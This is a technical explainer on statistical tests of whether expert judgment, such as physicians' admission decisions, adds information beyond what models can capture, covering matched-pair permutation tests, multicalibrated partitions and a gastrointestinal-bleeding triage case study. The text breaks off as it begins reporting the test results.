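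The bound is pessimistic because it treats every pair as the worst one and every mismatch as favoring rejection. But a researcher can't replace it with the true figure, because ε depends on admission probabilities that she doesn't know. If she assumed a value for ε, she could subtract the extra terms from her threshold. With ε = 0.001 and 40 pairs, a threshold of 0.05 would fall to about 0.01. With 100 pairs, the extra terms would exceed 0.05, so she could never reject.

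### More pairs or closer pairs

More pairs give the test more power, but each new pair is a worse match than the ones before it, because the procedure takes the closest pairs first. Adding pairs therefore increases both ε and L, which raises the false-positive bound.

Theorem 2 gives conditions under which the problem goes away as the data grow. It assumes that the expert's behavior is smooth, meaning that when two sets of features are a distance D apart, the probability of any given prediction differs between them by a factor of at most 1 + C × D, for some constant C. It does not assume that outcomes are smooth. With d continuous features scaled to run from 0 to 1, the distance within pairs shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d), and the false-positive rate approaches α if L grows more slowly than n^(1/d).

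When there are many features, n^(1/d) grows very slowly with the number of cases. With 10,000 cases, it is 10,000 for one feature but only 2.8 for nine. These are not literal limits on the number of pairs, because constants also matter, but with nine continuous features the theorem justifies using hardly any pairs. In practice, ExpertTest works best when the features take few values and many patients match exactly. However, if the features are coarse, physicians may appear to know something that is already in the full record.

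Alur and colleagues simulated the effect of using too many pairs. They drew three features at random between 0 and 10 and set the outcome and the prediction each equal to their sum plus separate noise, so the expert had no private information. With 500 cases, the false-positive rate rose steeply with the number of pairs, L, and when the test used all 250 possible pairs, it rejected the true null hypothesis in all 50 simulations. In a poorly matched pair, the case with the larger features tends to have both the higher outcome and the higher prediction, so swapping the predictions tends to make them less accurate, even though the features explain everything the expert knows. The test fails because it adjusts incompletely for the features, much as a straight-line regression does when the relationship is curved.

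The simplest safeguard is to look at the distances within pairs before choosing L. Alur and colleagues plot these distances and advise using knowledge of the field to judge whether the pairs are similar enough. The choice of L should not depend on the p-values, because the researcher could then keep trying values of L until one gave a small p-value.

Choosing a distance measure requires judging which differences between patients matter. Alur and colleagues scale every feature to run from 0 to 1 and use Euclidean distance, so a difference in a yes-or-no feature, such as whether the patient fainted, counts as much as the difference between the lowest and highest hemoglobin values. A good measure assigns a small distance to two records that physicians would treat alike. This may require giving some features more weight or refusing to match patients who differ on certain conditions. The choice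 of measure doesn't matter when every match is exact.

### Power, and what a failure to reject means

Exact matches keep the test valid whatever the loss function, but a poor choice can destroy its power. A loss that gave every dataset the same score could never lead to a meaningful rejection. Squared error is a sensible default for numerical forecasts. If a pair has outcomes y₁ and y₂ and predictions ŷ₁ and ŷ₂, swapping the predictions changes the total squared error by

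2 × (y₁ − y₂) × (ŷ₁ − ŷ₂)

Under squared error, swapping the predictions for two matched cases increases the total error if the case with the higher prediction also had the higher outcome. An expert who always forecasts 10 units too high gets the same test result as one without that bias, because the bias doesn't change the difference between her two predictions. Under absolute error, the bias can affect the result. If all her predictions are above all the outcomes, the total absolute error is the sum of the predictions minus the sum of the outcomes. No swap can change that total, so the test has no power to detect what she knows.

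With squared error, the test measures covariance within pairs. Like the generalised covariance measure, it can therefore miss effects that cancel out between groups of patients.

For yes-or-no data, power depends on the number of informative pairs, which can be a small fraction of L. If physicians' admission decisions are unrelated to outcomes, about 250 of 1,000 matched pairs will be informative when half of patients do badly and physicians admit half, but only about 17 when 5% do badly and physicians admit 10%. Among the 100 closest pairs in the emergency data of Alur and colleagues, 6 were informative. A strict sign test with four informative pairs can never reject at the 5% level, because random guessing would get all four right one time in 16, or 6.25% of the time.

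In another set of simulations, Alur and colleagues measured power when every pair was an exact match and contained one good and one bad outcome. The simulated expert put each pair in the right order with a fixed probability. When she was right 60% of the time, the test needed 1,200 cases, from which it used 150 pairs, to detect her skill in 80% of simulations. With 200 cases and 25 pairs, she had to be right about 75% of the time for the same power. With her success rate fixed at 70% and the number of cases at 600, the test detected her skill about half the time with 20 pairs and about 80% of the time with 40, and each further pair added less power. A strict sign test on 20 pairs would detect the same expert's skill 42% of the time.

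So an expert who orders 70% of informative pairs correctly could be very useful to a hospital but may well fail the test. When a test does not reject, the first thing to check is the number of informative pairs. The unmatched cases are also worth checking, because the closest pairs tend to be patients with common records, while a physician's knowledge may matter most for unusual patients who resemble nobody else in the data. If L is small, the test includes few such patients.

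Alur and colleagues acknowledge that ExpertTest does not scale well to many features, and that more sophisticated tests, such as kernel-based tests, would probably have more power in that setting. A researcher could also train one model on the features alone and another on the features plus the expert's prediction, and see which predicts new cases better. Alur and colleagues consider this a useful complement, but most learning algorithms don't supply a p-value as easy to interpret as ExpertTest's.

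### Shuffling within bins

Pairs are the smallest groups within which a researcher can shuffle predictions. Kim, Neykov and colleagues (2022) studied shuffling within groups more generally in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*. They divide the range of the features into bins, shuffle one of the two variables being tested among the cases in each bin, and compare a statistic from the original data with its values after shuffling.

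Kim and colleagues first show that when features are discrete, a test's power depends on how often the same combination of feature values repeats. If repeats are very unlikely, a test that is valid for all discrete distributions has almost no power, much as a test that is valid for every distribution does no better than random rejection when the features are continuous. Rounding hemoglobin to one decimal place therefore helps only if it makes enough patients identical on all their features at once.

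When exact repeats are scarce, the test has to assume smoothness and use bins narrow enough that the cases in each are nearly alike. Kim and colleagues calculate the required width for one feature running from 0 to 1, where smoothness means that the distributions of the decision and the outcome both change at a limited rate as the feature changes. If we measure that change by total variation, the bin width has to shrink faster than n^(−1/2), where n is the number of cases. If we use Hellinger distance, which makes the assumption stricter, the width only has to shrink faster than n^(−1/4). For 10,000 cases, these rates correspond to 100 and 10 bins respectively, and the researcher should use well over the number for the chosen measure.

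A larger sample thus makes false positives harder to control if the bins stay the same. Small differences between cases in the same bin create a slight association between decisions and outcomes, which the test will detect with enough data. Kim and colleagues prove that bins wider than their limits allow are not safe for every statistic. They construct a local permutation test with such bins whose false-positive rate comes arbitrarily close to 100%.

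But bins that are too narrow reduce the test's power, because a bin with one case contributes nothing. For yes-or-no decisions and outcomes, and one continuous feature, they show that about n^(2/5) bins gives the best achievable rate of detection. When n is 10,000, that is 40 bins of 250 cases each, which is enough under the Hellinger assumption but too few under the weaker one. Their partial remedy is *double-binning*, which calculates the statistic in wide bins but shuffles only within narrower bins inside them. This keeps the test valid for somewhat rougher relationships and reduces power by at most a constant factor.

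### Choosing the bins from the data

When bins have fixed boundaries, some can be nearly empty and others crowded. Chen, Hore and Barber (2026), in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, let the researcher choose the bins after seeing the features but not the decisions or outcomes. She can then put the same number of cases in every bin. With two cases per bin, the method is very close to ExpertTest.

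Their false-positive bound is often much tighter than that of Alur and colleagues. For pairs, the excess over α is at most

4 × (sum over pairs of D₁ × D₂)

where D₁ is the total variation distance between the distributions of the expert's prediction for the two records, and D₂ is the same for the outcome. For yes-or-no variables these are just differences in probability. Take again the 100 pairs in which admission rates are 80% and 78%, and suppose that the risk of a bad outcome also differs by two percentage points. The excess is at most 4 × 100 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.16, compared with 0.95 under the earlier bound. If both differences are one point, it is at most 0.04.

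The bound multiplies the two differences, so a pair adds little to it if either difference is small. Suppose a hospital protocol sends patients to different wards on either side of a hemoglobin cutoff. The physicians' decisions jump at the cutoff, which violates the smoothness condition in ExpertTest's second theorem. But if the patients' risk changes gradually there, D₂ is small for pairs that straddle the cutoff, and these pairs add little to the bound.

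Chen and colleagues get a further improvement for statistics that are sums over bins, provided no single bin dominates the total. ExpertTest's usual losses are sums of this kind. With one feature and smoothness in total variation, the number of bins only has to grow faster than n^(2/5), instead of n^(1/2). If we apply the same reasoning to pairs with d features, the number of pairs, L, can grow at any rate slower than n^(4/d), as long as decisions and outcomes are both smooth and a steady share of the pairs is informative. For nine features and 10,000 cases, n^(4/d) is about 60, compared with 2.8 for the earlier theorem. These results are still about large samples. The rule would allow all the cases to be paired when there are three features, but Alur and colleagues found a false-positive rate of 100% in that setting with 500 cases.

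Small bins lose surprisingly little power. Chen and colleagues compare their test with an ideal one that uses the true distributions, which are unknown in practice. Their model is much like that of the informed expert, with the same hidden U added to both variables. For weak effects and bins of m cases, the ratio of signal to noise is √((m − 1)/m) times that of the ideal test. This is 0.71 for pairs, which is like discarding half the data, and 0.91 for bins of six. Reducing numerical data to whether each pair is in the right order lowers the figure for pairs to 0.45, which is like keeping only a fifth of the data, so a researcher with numerical forecasts and outcomes should use the sizes of the differences. This further loss does not apply to yes-or-no data, which have no sizes to discard. In the example of the hundred patients, the standardized score is about 4.1 when we shuffle all the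 decisions together and about 2.7 when we use pairs.

Simulations with a single feature gave similar results. Bins of six cases had nearly as much power as the ideal test, and bins with equal numbers of cases did better than intervals of equal width. Very large bins sometimes appeared more powerful than the ideal test, but only because they rejected true null hypotheses far too often. Chen and colleagues conclude that large bins are risky and have limited benefit. With many features, even groups of six may be too large, since a patient's fifth-closest match is usually much less similar than the closest.

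*Testing conditional independence under isotonicity* (2025) also swaps values within matched pairs, but it puts the pairs in order and justifies the swaps by assuming a monotone relationship instead of smoothness. For admissions, this would mean that physicians never become less likely to admit a patient as the recorded risk goes up. This assumption may be easier to defend for a single risk score than for a long list of features.

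## Groups of cases that a class of models cannot tell apart

Exact matches are scarce even when the inputs are coarse. Alur and colleagues sorted 2,893 emergency patients by the nine coarse inputs to the Glasgow-Blatchford score and got 669 groups, or about four patients per group. Pooling the groups can show that physicians add information on average. To find out which patients they add it for, a hospital would have to run 669 tests, most of them on a handful of patients. Each test would need a p-value below about 0.00007 after a standard correction for the number of tests. Exact matching does not work for X-ray images, because no two are the same.

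Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, drop the requirement that matched cases look alike. They start from a class of models that an organization could feasibly use, and put cases in the same group if no model in the class can predict which of them will turn out badly. The records in a group may differ a great deal, as long as the models can't use the differences. They then test whether the expert can still tell the cases apart.

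### What makes a group indistinguishable

The *model class*, F, might consist of eight existing X-ray models, all linear regressions on the features, or all decision trees that ask at most three questions. Outcomes, expert predictions and model outputs all run from 0 to 1. A group of cases S is *α-indistinguishable* if every model f in F satisfies

|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α

So within the group, no model's output rises or falls with the outcome by more than a small tolerance, α.

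Whether a tolerance is small depends on the largest possible covariance, which is 1/4 here. A quantity between 0 and 1 varies most when it is 0 half the time and 1 half the time. Every value is then 1/2 away from the average, so the variance is 1/4, and the covariance of two quantities between 0 and 1 can't exceed 1/4 either. A tolerance of 0.005 is therefore 2% of the maximum.

A *multicalibrated partition* divides all cases into non-overlapping α-indistinguishable groups. For example, 10% of patients might do badly in one group and 80% in another. Knowing a patient's group then helps a lot in predicting their outcome, but once we know it, the models add almost no further information.

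Suppose a hospital records whether each patient has a certain condition and whether they take a certain medicine, and all four combinations are equally common. The medicine protects patients who have the condition and harms those who don't. The outcome is bad for 30% of patients with both or neither, and for 70% of patients with exactly one. Overall, the outcome is bad for half of the patients with the condition and half of those without it, and the same is true of the medicine. A model that adds up points for the two items therefore has zero covariance with the outcome, whatever points it gives. If F contains only such models, all four kinds of patient belong to a single group with α = 0.

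The choice of F determines how large the groups can be. If F contains a single risk score, patients with equal scores form an indistinguishable group. If F contains every possible function of the features, patients are indistinguishable when they have identical records, or different records but exactly the same risk given their records, so the groups can in principle still be larger than those from exact matching.

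### Where the idea came from

Computer scientists developed these partitions while working on algorithmic fairness. A predictor is *calibrated* if, among the cases to which it gives a probability of 60%, the event happens 60% of the time. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, point out that this is a weak guarantee. A lender could give every member of a disadvantaged community the community's average probability of repaying. These predictions would be calibrated for the community, but the lender would turn away members who would have repaid.

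Their remedy, *multicalibration*, requires predictions to be calibrated within every subgroup that some computation in a chosen class can pick out from the data, such as a combination of four attributes or a small decision tree. If a computation in the class can identify the creditworthy members of the community, the lender's predictions have to be right for them on average. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also showed how to make an existing predictor multicalibrated without reducing its accuracy. But learning a multicalibrated predictor is as hard as *weak agnostic learning*, which means finding a model that does slightly better than guessing whenever some model in the class does clearly better than guessing. For rich classes this can take an impractical amount of computation.

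Dwork and colleagues then used a notion from cryptography to define *outcome indistinguishability*, which they connected to multicalibration. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, explain it by comparing real outcomes with simulated ones. Each simulated outcome is a coin flip that comes up "bad outcome" with the probability the predictor gives for that patient. The predictor is multicalibrated exactly when the real and simulated data look the same to anyone who sees only the prediction, the outcome and whether the patient belongs to a given subgroup in the class. Among patients with the same predicted probability, the simulated outcomes are flips of identical coins, which no model can predict. If the real outcomes look the same, no model in the class can predict them either, so these patients form an indistinguishable group.

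The definition in terms of covariance comes from Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021), in *Omnipredictors*. They wanted a single predictor that would serve people who weigh errors differently. Daily aspirin and cardiac catheterization, for instance, carry different risks, although the decision to recommend either may depend on the same probability of heart disease. They proved that predicting the average outcome in each group of a multicalibrated partition is enough. Each user can apply a simple rule to turn these averages into decisions, and will do almost as well as with the model in F that is best for her own loss function. The result covers loss functions that are convex and not too steep, including squared error.

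A partition for F also covers weighted averages of models in F, even those outside F, because the covariance of a weighted average is the weighted average of the covariances. It may not cover a model from F with a cutoff applied. In the example, suppose a table gives one point for the condition and one for the medicine. The total has zero covariance with the outcome, but a rule that flags patients with two points has a covariance of 0.25 × (0.30 − 0.50) = −0.05, because only 30% of patients with both do badly. A hospital that will use its models with cutoffs should therefore include the resulting rules in F.

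Gopalan and colleagues mostly require the covariances to be small only on average over the groups, because very rare groups are impossible to check. If the average for a model is at most α, no more than a tenth of cases can be in groups where that model's covariance is 10α or more. Alur, Raghavan and Shah apply the limit to every group, which makes their theorems simpler to state. They note that the theorems still describe a typical group under the weaker definition.

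### Finding the groups

When F contains only a few models, we can group cases by the models' outputs. If every model gives the same output to every patient in a group, all the covariances are zero. Alur and colleagues show that a group is still α-indistinguishable if each model's outputs differ by at most 4α within it. A quantity with a range of 4α has a standard deviation of at most 2α, and the outcome's standard deviation is at most 1/2, so their covariance is at most α. For a tolerance of 0.005, it is enough that any two patients in a group have scores within 0.02 of each other on every model.

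This method needs only the models' outputs, so an organization can use it on models whose training data it has never seen. Eight yes-or-no models can give 256 combinations of answers. A clustering algorithm can merge similar combinations, as Alur and colleagues do for chest X-rays, but merging increases α. If a model answers "yes" for 95% of a group and "no" for the rest, its covariance with the outcome could be as high as 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05. If each model gives the same answer for every case in a group, no vote or other combination of the models can tell those cases apart either, with or without cutoffs.

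An infinite class needs another approach unless all its models are smooth. If no model's output changes by more than L for each unit of distance between patients' records, any group of patients whose records are within 4α/L of one another is α-indistinguishable. Grouping patients this way is close to the matching in ExpertTest and has the same weakness when there are many features. With L = 1, α = 0.005 and features that run from 0 to 1, each group can span only 0.02. Even if we measure distance by the largest difference on any one feature, dividing nine features this finely gives 50⁹ cells, or about two million billion.

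*Multicalibration as Boosting for Regression* (Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues, 2023) does not divide up the features directly. It uses boosting, which builds a strong predictor by fitting many weak ones in turn. Its algorithm, LSBoost, works as follows.

1. Start with any predictor h, such as one that gives every case the average outcome, and round its outputs to a grid, for example 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.
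2. Sort the cases into *level sets*, each containing the cases with the same rounded prediction.
3. Within each level set, find the model in F with the smallest squared error.
4. Replace the predictions in each level set with that model's predictions, and round again.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until a round reduces the total squared error by less than a chosen minimum, then go back to the predictor from before that round.

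The groups are the level sets of the final predictor. The algorithm has to stop, because squared error starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below zero. If the chosen minimum reduction per round is 0.001, at most 1,000 rounds can meet it.

The models cannot tell cases in a group apart because any model that covaried with the outcome within the group would have improved the predictions there. Suppose every case in a level set has prediction v, and for some model f the average of f(X) × (Y − v) is a > 0. Adding a/E[f(X)²] times f(X) to v then reduces squared error in the level set by at least a²/E[f(X)²], which is at least a² when f takes values between 0 and 1. Step 3 would have found this improvement or a larger one, as long as F also contains rescaled and shifted versions of its models, as linear regression does.

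Alur and colleagues turn this into a condition on the final predictor. If no model in F, including the rescaled versions, reduces squared error by a² or more in any level set, then every level set is 2a-indistinguishable to the models in F whose outputs range from 0 to 1. For α = 0.005, a is 0.0025, so the largest possible reduction must be below a², or about 0.000006.

In the medicine example, LSBoost with points tables starts by predicting 50% for everyone. No table does better, so it stops immediately and leaves all patients in one group. If F contains decision trees with two questions, the first round finds the tree that uses both items and predicts 30% or 70%. No tree improves on those predictions, so LSBoost stops with two groups.

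### What the expert's prediction must add

To combine the expert's predictions with the groups, we fit a separate regression of the outcome on her prediction Ŷ in each group. For a patient in group k, the combined prediction is γₖ + βₖŶ, where γₖ and βₖ minimize squared error in that group. If her predictions are uncorrelated with the outcome there, βₖ is zero and they don't affect the combined prediction. If they tend to be higher when the outcome is lower, βₖ is negative, so a higher prediction from her lowers the combined one.

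Theorem 4.1 in Alur, Raghavan and Shah compares this regression with the models. For every model f in F and every group k,

Eₖ[(Y − γₖ − βₖŶ)²] + 4Covₖ(Y, Ŷ)² ≤ Eₖ[(Y − f(X))²] + 2α

where the subscript k means that we average only over cases in the group. The regression's squared error is therefore lower than that of any model in F by at least four times the squared covariance, less 2α. We can derive this in three steps.

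First, no model in F can do much better than predicting the group's average outcome for everyone. The squared error of f is

Var(Y) + Var(f) − 2Cov(f, Y) + (E[Y] − E[f])²

The second and fourth terms can't be negative, and the covariance is at most α, so the error is at least Var(Y) − 2α. Predicting the average gives an error of exactly Var(Y).

Second, regressing Y on the expert's prediction Ŷ reduces the error from Var(Y) to Var(Y) − Cov(Y, Ŷ)²/Var(Ŷ), the usual formula for a regression with one explanatory variable.

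Third, Ŷ lies between 0 and 1, so its variance is at most 1/4. The reduction is Cov(Y, Ŷ)² divided by this variance, so it is at least 4Cov(Y, Ŷ)².

In a hypothetical group, physicians admit half of the patients, and 60% of those admitted and 40% of those sent home do badly. The covariance between admission and a bad outcome is 0.30 − 0.25 = 0.05. Predicting 50% for everyone gives a squared error of 0.25, while the regression predicts 60% for admitted patients and 40% for the others, which gives an error of 0.24. No model in F can have an error below 0.25 − 2α, so the regression's guaranteed gain is 0.01 − 2α. This is 0.008 when α = 0.001, and no gain is guaranteed when α is 0.005 or above.

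The gain can be larger than the guarantee. If the physicians admitted 80% of patients and the covariance was still 0.05, the variance of their decisions would be 0.16 and the regression would reduce the error by about 0.016. The theorem assumes that we know the true averages in each group, but in practice we have to estimate them. With 100 patients, the margin of error for the covariance would be about 0.05, as large as the covariance.

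For squared error and yes-or-no outcomes, the earlier result of Gopalan and colleagues gives 4α instead of the theorem's 2α. With 4α, the physicians' guarantee would have disappeared at α = 0.0025. Alur and colleagues also extend the result to numerical outcomes.

Instead of giving a number or a decision, the expert could write notes that a language model turns into a prediction. The same guarantee holds for that prediction if rescaling can't improve it. If rescaling would reduce its squared error by up to η, the guaranteed gain falls by η. The guarantee then depends on the covariance between the outcome and the prediction made from the notes, so the expert's information can still be lost if the model interprets good notes poorly.

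### Whether a model could explain the expert's signal

An expert can improve on every model in a class and still be using something that one of the models already captures. Theorem 4.3 deals with this possibility for models that give yes-or-no answers. It supposes that in each group some model in F *explains* the expert's signal, which means that once we know the model's answer, her prediction says nothing more about the outcome. Her covariance with the outcome then has to satisfy

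|Covₖ(Y, Ŷ)| ≤ √(α/2)

A larger covariance in any group is a certificate that the supposition is false.

The proof splits the covariance between prediction and outcome into two parts. One part is the covariance among patients who get the same answer from the model, which is zero if the model explains her signal. The other part comes from differences in average outcome and average prediction between patients who get different answers. It is at most the product of the standard deviations of those two sets of averages. The standard deviation of her average predictions is at most 1/2. The variance of the average outcomes is at most 2α, because the model's answers have a covariance of at most α with the outcome, so their standard deviation is at most √(2α). The product is at most 1/2 × √(2α) = √(α/2).

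For a covariance of 0.05, this limit is low enough only if α is below 0.005. The gain in Theorem 4.1 also disappears at α = 0.005, and the two thresholds are equal for any covariance.

However, the limit in Theorem 4.3 is looser than necessary. With a yes-or-no model, the second part of the covariance is exactly Cov(f, Y) times the difference between the expert's average prediction where the model outputs "yes" and where it outputs "no". That difference can't exceed 1, so if the model explains her signal, her covariance with the outcome is at most α. A covariance of 0.05 is then a certificate for any α below 0.05, which is ten times the published threshold.

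| Tolerance α | Guaranteed gain, 0.01 − 2α | Published limit, √(α/2) | Direct limit, α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.022 | 0.001 |
| 0.0025 | 0.005 | 0.035 | 0.0025 |
| 0.005 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.005 |
| 0.02 | none | 0.100 | 0.02 |
| 0.05 | none | 0.158 | 0.05 |

With α = 0.02, some model in F might predict as well as the regression on the physicians' decisions, so the first theorem gives no guarantee. But the direct limit implies that no single model in F could account for the information in those decisions. If a model did predict as well, it and the physicians would have to be capturing different information, which is a reason to try combining them.

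The certificate rules out only explanations that use one model per group. Alur and colleagues make the stronger claim that it shows no subset of the models can fully explain the expert's information, but the medicine example is an exception. Suppose F contains just two yes-or-no models, one indicating the condition and the other the medicine. A physician who predicts a bad outcome for patients with exactly one of the two gets the certificate, because her predictions have a covariance of 0.10 with the outcome and α is zero. Yet the two models together completely explain her predictions, although neither does alone.

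### Private information, or better use of the same record

That physician reads two entries in the record and knows how they interact, so she has no private information. Theorem 4.1 guarantees that she improves on every points table by at least 4 × 0.10² = 0.04, which is correct because her error is 0.21 and theirs is at least 0.25. But a hospital could get the same improvement from a decision tree with two questions. When F is limited, the test can't distinguish her from a physician who notices something at the bedside.

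Alur and colleagues want to know whether human judgment provides something that no model in F does, but they leave open how. The expert may have information missing from X, use a rule outside F, or do both. Alur and colleagues offer two ways to choose F, which answer different questions.

The first is to let F contain the models that an organization could use, given its data, its computers and any need for models that people can interpret. A positive result then means that the expert offers something those models don't. For a hospital that can use only simple models, it matters little whether the expert's advantage comes from private information or a better rule.

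The second is to let F represent the limits of human reasoning, for example every rule that a computation of limited size can carry out. If the expert's reasoning also stays within F, any prediction that no model in F can reproduce must use information from outside the record. A test based on this reading would detect private information, but it is hard to apply. Physicians surely reason with more than three-question trees, and the groups are likely to be very hard to find for a class broad enough to include everything a physician might do with a record.

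A theorem by Globus-Harris and colleagues shows what F would need. The best possible predictor from X gives each case the true average outcome for its record. They prove that multicalibration always leads to this predictor if, and only if, F satisfies a *weak learning condition*. For any set of cases where the best possible predictor does better than a constant, F must contain a model that also does better than a constant, even if only slightly. (This is for α = 0 and a class that contains rescaled and shifted versions of its models.)

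When the condition holds, all the patients in a level set have the same true risk given their records. Within that set, the predictions of an expert without private information can't covary with the outcome, because nothing in the record would help her rank the patients. A non-zero covariance would therefore prove that she has private information. Points tables fail the condition in the medicine example because, for the four kinds of patient together, the best predictor beats a constant and no table does. A hospital can't check the condition directly on real data, since it would need to know the best possible predictor.

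The theorem also shows why F can contain many models and still be weak. Globus-Harris and colleagues give the example of a class of very many randomly chosen subgroups. Predicting the population average for everyone is approximately multicalibrated for this class, because random subgroups have about the same average outcome. The whole population would then form one group, and an expert who knew the most obvious risk factor would pass the test.

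### Richer classes and rival partitions

A positive result can disappear when F gets richer. If the hospital adds two-question trees to its points tables, the four kinds of patient split into a low-risk and a high-risk group. The physician makes the same prediction for everyone in each group, so her covariance falls from 0.10 to zero although her knowledge hasn't changed. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that a richer class might make human judgment unnecessary, and they test people against an infinite class of trees as well as a short list of existing models. They argue that with more data, researchers can use richer and richer classes and so approach the claim that the expert adds something to every algorithm. Richer classes need more data because they generally require more and smaller groups.

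The same class can have more than one multicalibrated partition, and the choice between them can decide the result. In the points-table example, one valid partition puts all four kinds of patient in a single group. Another separates patients who have exactly one of the two items from those who have both or neither. Within each of these two groups, every patient has the same risk, so the tables again have zero covariance with the outcome, and α is zero in both partitions. The physician's covariance with the outcome is 0.10 under the first partition and zero under the second, even though the data, the physician and F are the same. The second partition already captures the interaction, which no points table can, so she has nothing to add.

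Both results are consistent with the theorems, which establish what follows if the expert's covariance is large in a given partition but don't imply that it will be large in every valid one. A negative result therefore doesn't show that she adds nothing to the models in F, since the partition may already capture the information she contributes.

Alur and colleagues recognize that partitions are not always unique, and they give no rule for choosing one. They reply that a hospital can still test whether the expert's judgment improves predictions in any group it has. They also argue that searching all possible subsets for those where people do best would be impossible in practice, and that the theory at least suggests where to look. This defense is reasonable if researchers fix the partition before they see any p-values, as with the number of pairs in ExpertTest. Even then, the boosting algorithm's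 settings, such as its starting predictor and grid size, can affect which groups it finds.

### When nobody can check the tolerance

Both theorems assume that α is known, but a hospital has to estimate it. Suppose a model's yes-or-no predictions and the outcome are each evenly split within a group. Estimating the covariance for this one model to within 0.005, with 95% confidence, takes about 9,600 patients in that group, more than three times the 2,893 in the entire triage dataset. If F is infinite, the hospital has to bound the largest covariance of any model in the class, and some models will appear to exceed the tolerance by chance.

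The boosting algorithm can't remove this uncertainty. Globus-Harris and colleagues prove that its guarantees carry over to new cases if the sample is large enough, and the required size grows in proportion to a measure of F's complexity. With a smaller sample, the algorithm may miss an improvement that a model in F could make and stop too early. The groups will then be too coarse, and the expert may get credit for distinctions that the models could have learned. Poorly matched pairs in ExpertTest also favor the expert.

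Alur and colleagues say they can't necessarily verify the condition in their own experiments. They use the theory as a guide to choosing groups, then directly measure how well people perform within them. If physicians' decisions predict outcomes in a group, on patients whose data wasn't used to form it, the hospital has good reason to use those decisions there, whatever α is. The claim that no model in F could do the same still depends on α. A hospital can partly test that claim by fitting new models from F within each group and testing them on new patients. If a model succeeds, the hospital needs to split the group and test the physicians' decisions again in each part.

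## Emergency triage for gastrointestinal bleeding

Hospitals in the United States treat about 530,000 people a year for acute gastrointestinal bleeding. Emergency physicians must decide which of them to admit. According to figures cited by Alur and colleagues, about 45% of patients with suspected upper-gut bleeding and 32% of those with suspected lower-gut bleeding need urgent treatment. The cause of the bleeding is often hard to determine from a patient's appearance and symptoms. An endoscopy or colonoscopy can usually identify it, but both are invasive and expensive, especially at short notice.

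Alur and colleagues applied ExpertTest to this decision in 2023 and the indistinguishable-groups method in 2024, using the same patients both times. They treat the decision as a choice between admitting patients and sending them home, but *Evaluation and treatment of gastrointestinal bleeding in patients taking anticoagulants* (2024) suggests a middle option, an observation unit, for some stable patients.

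### The score

Researchers in the United Kingdom created the Glasgow-Blatchford Score in 2000 from data on 1,748 patients, as *Risk stratification and scoring systems in upper and lower gastrointestinal bleeding* (2025) recounts. It predicts whether a patient will need a blood transfusion or treatment to stop the bleeding, or will die within 30 days. It needs no endoscopy, only nine things that staff can establish soon after the patient arrives:

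- four measurements, namely blood urea nitrogen, hemoglobin, systolic blood pressure and pulse, which the score converts into a few bands each
- four yes-or-no items, namely heart failure, liver disease, fainting, and black, tarry stools (melena)
- the patient's sex, which affects only how many points a given hemoglobin level earns.

The total score ranges from 0 to 23. US and international guidelines advise that patients who score 0 or 1 can go home and have further tests as outpatients. *Comparative performance of pre- and post-endoscopic risk scores for outcome prediction* (2026) calls the score the most widely used for finding low-risk patients.

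The score omits much of the information a hospital would normally have on file, including the patient's age. The Oakland Score, an alternative for lower gastrointestinal bleeding, includes age and any previous admission for such bleeding, according to *Oakland score to identify low-risk patients with lower gastrointestinal bleeding performs well* (2025). Physicians who considered age would therefore be using information that is missing from the nine inputs but that an algorithm could easily have.

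### The patients and the outcome

The data cover 3,617 patients who came to one of three hospitals in a large academic health system between 2014 and 2018. Alur and colleagues searched the records for patients who had vomited blood or passed black stools or red blood, and checked the charts by hand. They excluded patients whose symptoms had another cause, such as a nosebleed, and those missing any of the score's inputs. They also excluded ten patients whose records did not clearly show whether the physician had admitted them.

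The outcome Y is adverse if any of the following happens:

1. The patient needs urgent treatment in the hospital to stop the bleeding, whether by endoscopy, interventional radiology or surgery. An endoscopy or colonoscopy that only looks for the cause does not count.
2. The patient dies within 30 days of the emergency visit.
3. The physician sends the patient home, and the patient returns and enters the hospital within 30 days.

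Admitting a patient counts as a forecast that one of these things will happen. About 42% of patients had an adverse outcome.

This definition differs from the one the score's designers had in mind because it adds readmission and leaves out transfusion. If a physician admits a patient who needs several units of blood but no procedure, and who then recovers, the admission counts as a mistake, though many physicians would disagree. Both the physicians and the score therefore look more wasteful than they would if transfusions counted. Definitions and patient populations vary a lot in this field. *Machine learning in the assessment and management of acute gastrointestinal bleeding* (2024) describes a review of 14 studies in which the share of patients needing intervention ranged from 12% to 76%.

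The readmission data also have gaps, because they count only patients who returned to the same health system with bleeding. Someone who went home and bled again in another city would appear in the data as a correct discharge. Admission might also affect which outcomes the hospital records, although Alur and colleagues think this problem is limited because a gastroenterologist, rather than the emergency physician, usually decides whether to treat the bleeding.

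### Physicians against a simple cutoff

Alur and colleagues compared the physicians' decisions with a rule that admits every patient who scores above a fixed cutoff. *Sensitivity* is the share of patients with an adverse outcome whom the rule admits, and *specificity* is the share of patients without one whom it sends home.

| Who decides | Share admitted | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
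| Physicians | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.24 |
| Admit if score is above 0 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.33 |
| Admit if score is above 2 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.43 |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.84 |

The cutoff of 7 gives the highest accuracy, but no hospital could use it because using it would have meant sending home about 400 of the roughly 1,500 patients who had an adverse outcome. The physicians sent home about 15 of them.

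The guideline cutoff of 1 is a more realistic alternative. Compared with the physicians' decisions, using it would have sent home about 190 more patients who turned out to be fine and about 15 more who were not. These counts are rough because the published rates are rounded. Alur and colleagues call the score arguably better than the physicians, but that depends on how many unnecessary admissions a hospital would accept to avoid one missed bleed.

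### What ExpertTest found

For the 2023 test, Alur and colleagues matched patients on the nine inputs and created 1,000 altered datasets. They repeated this with different numbers of pairs, up to the maximum of 1,808.

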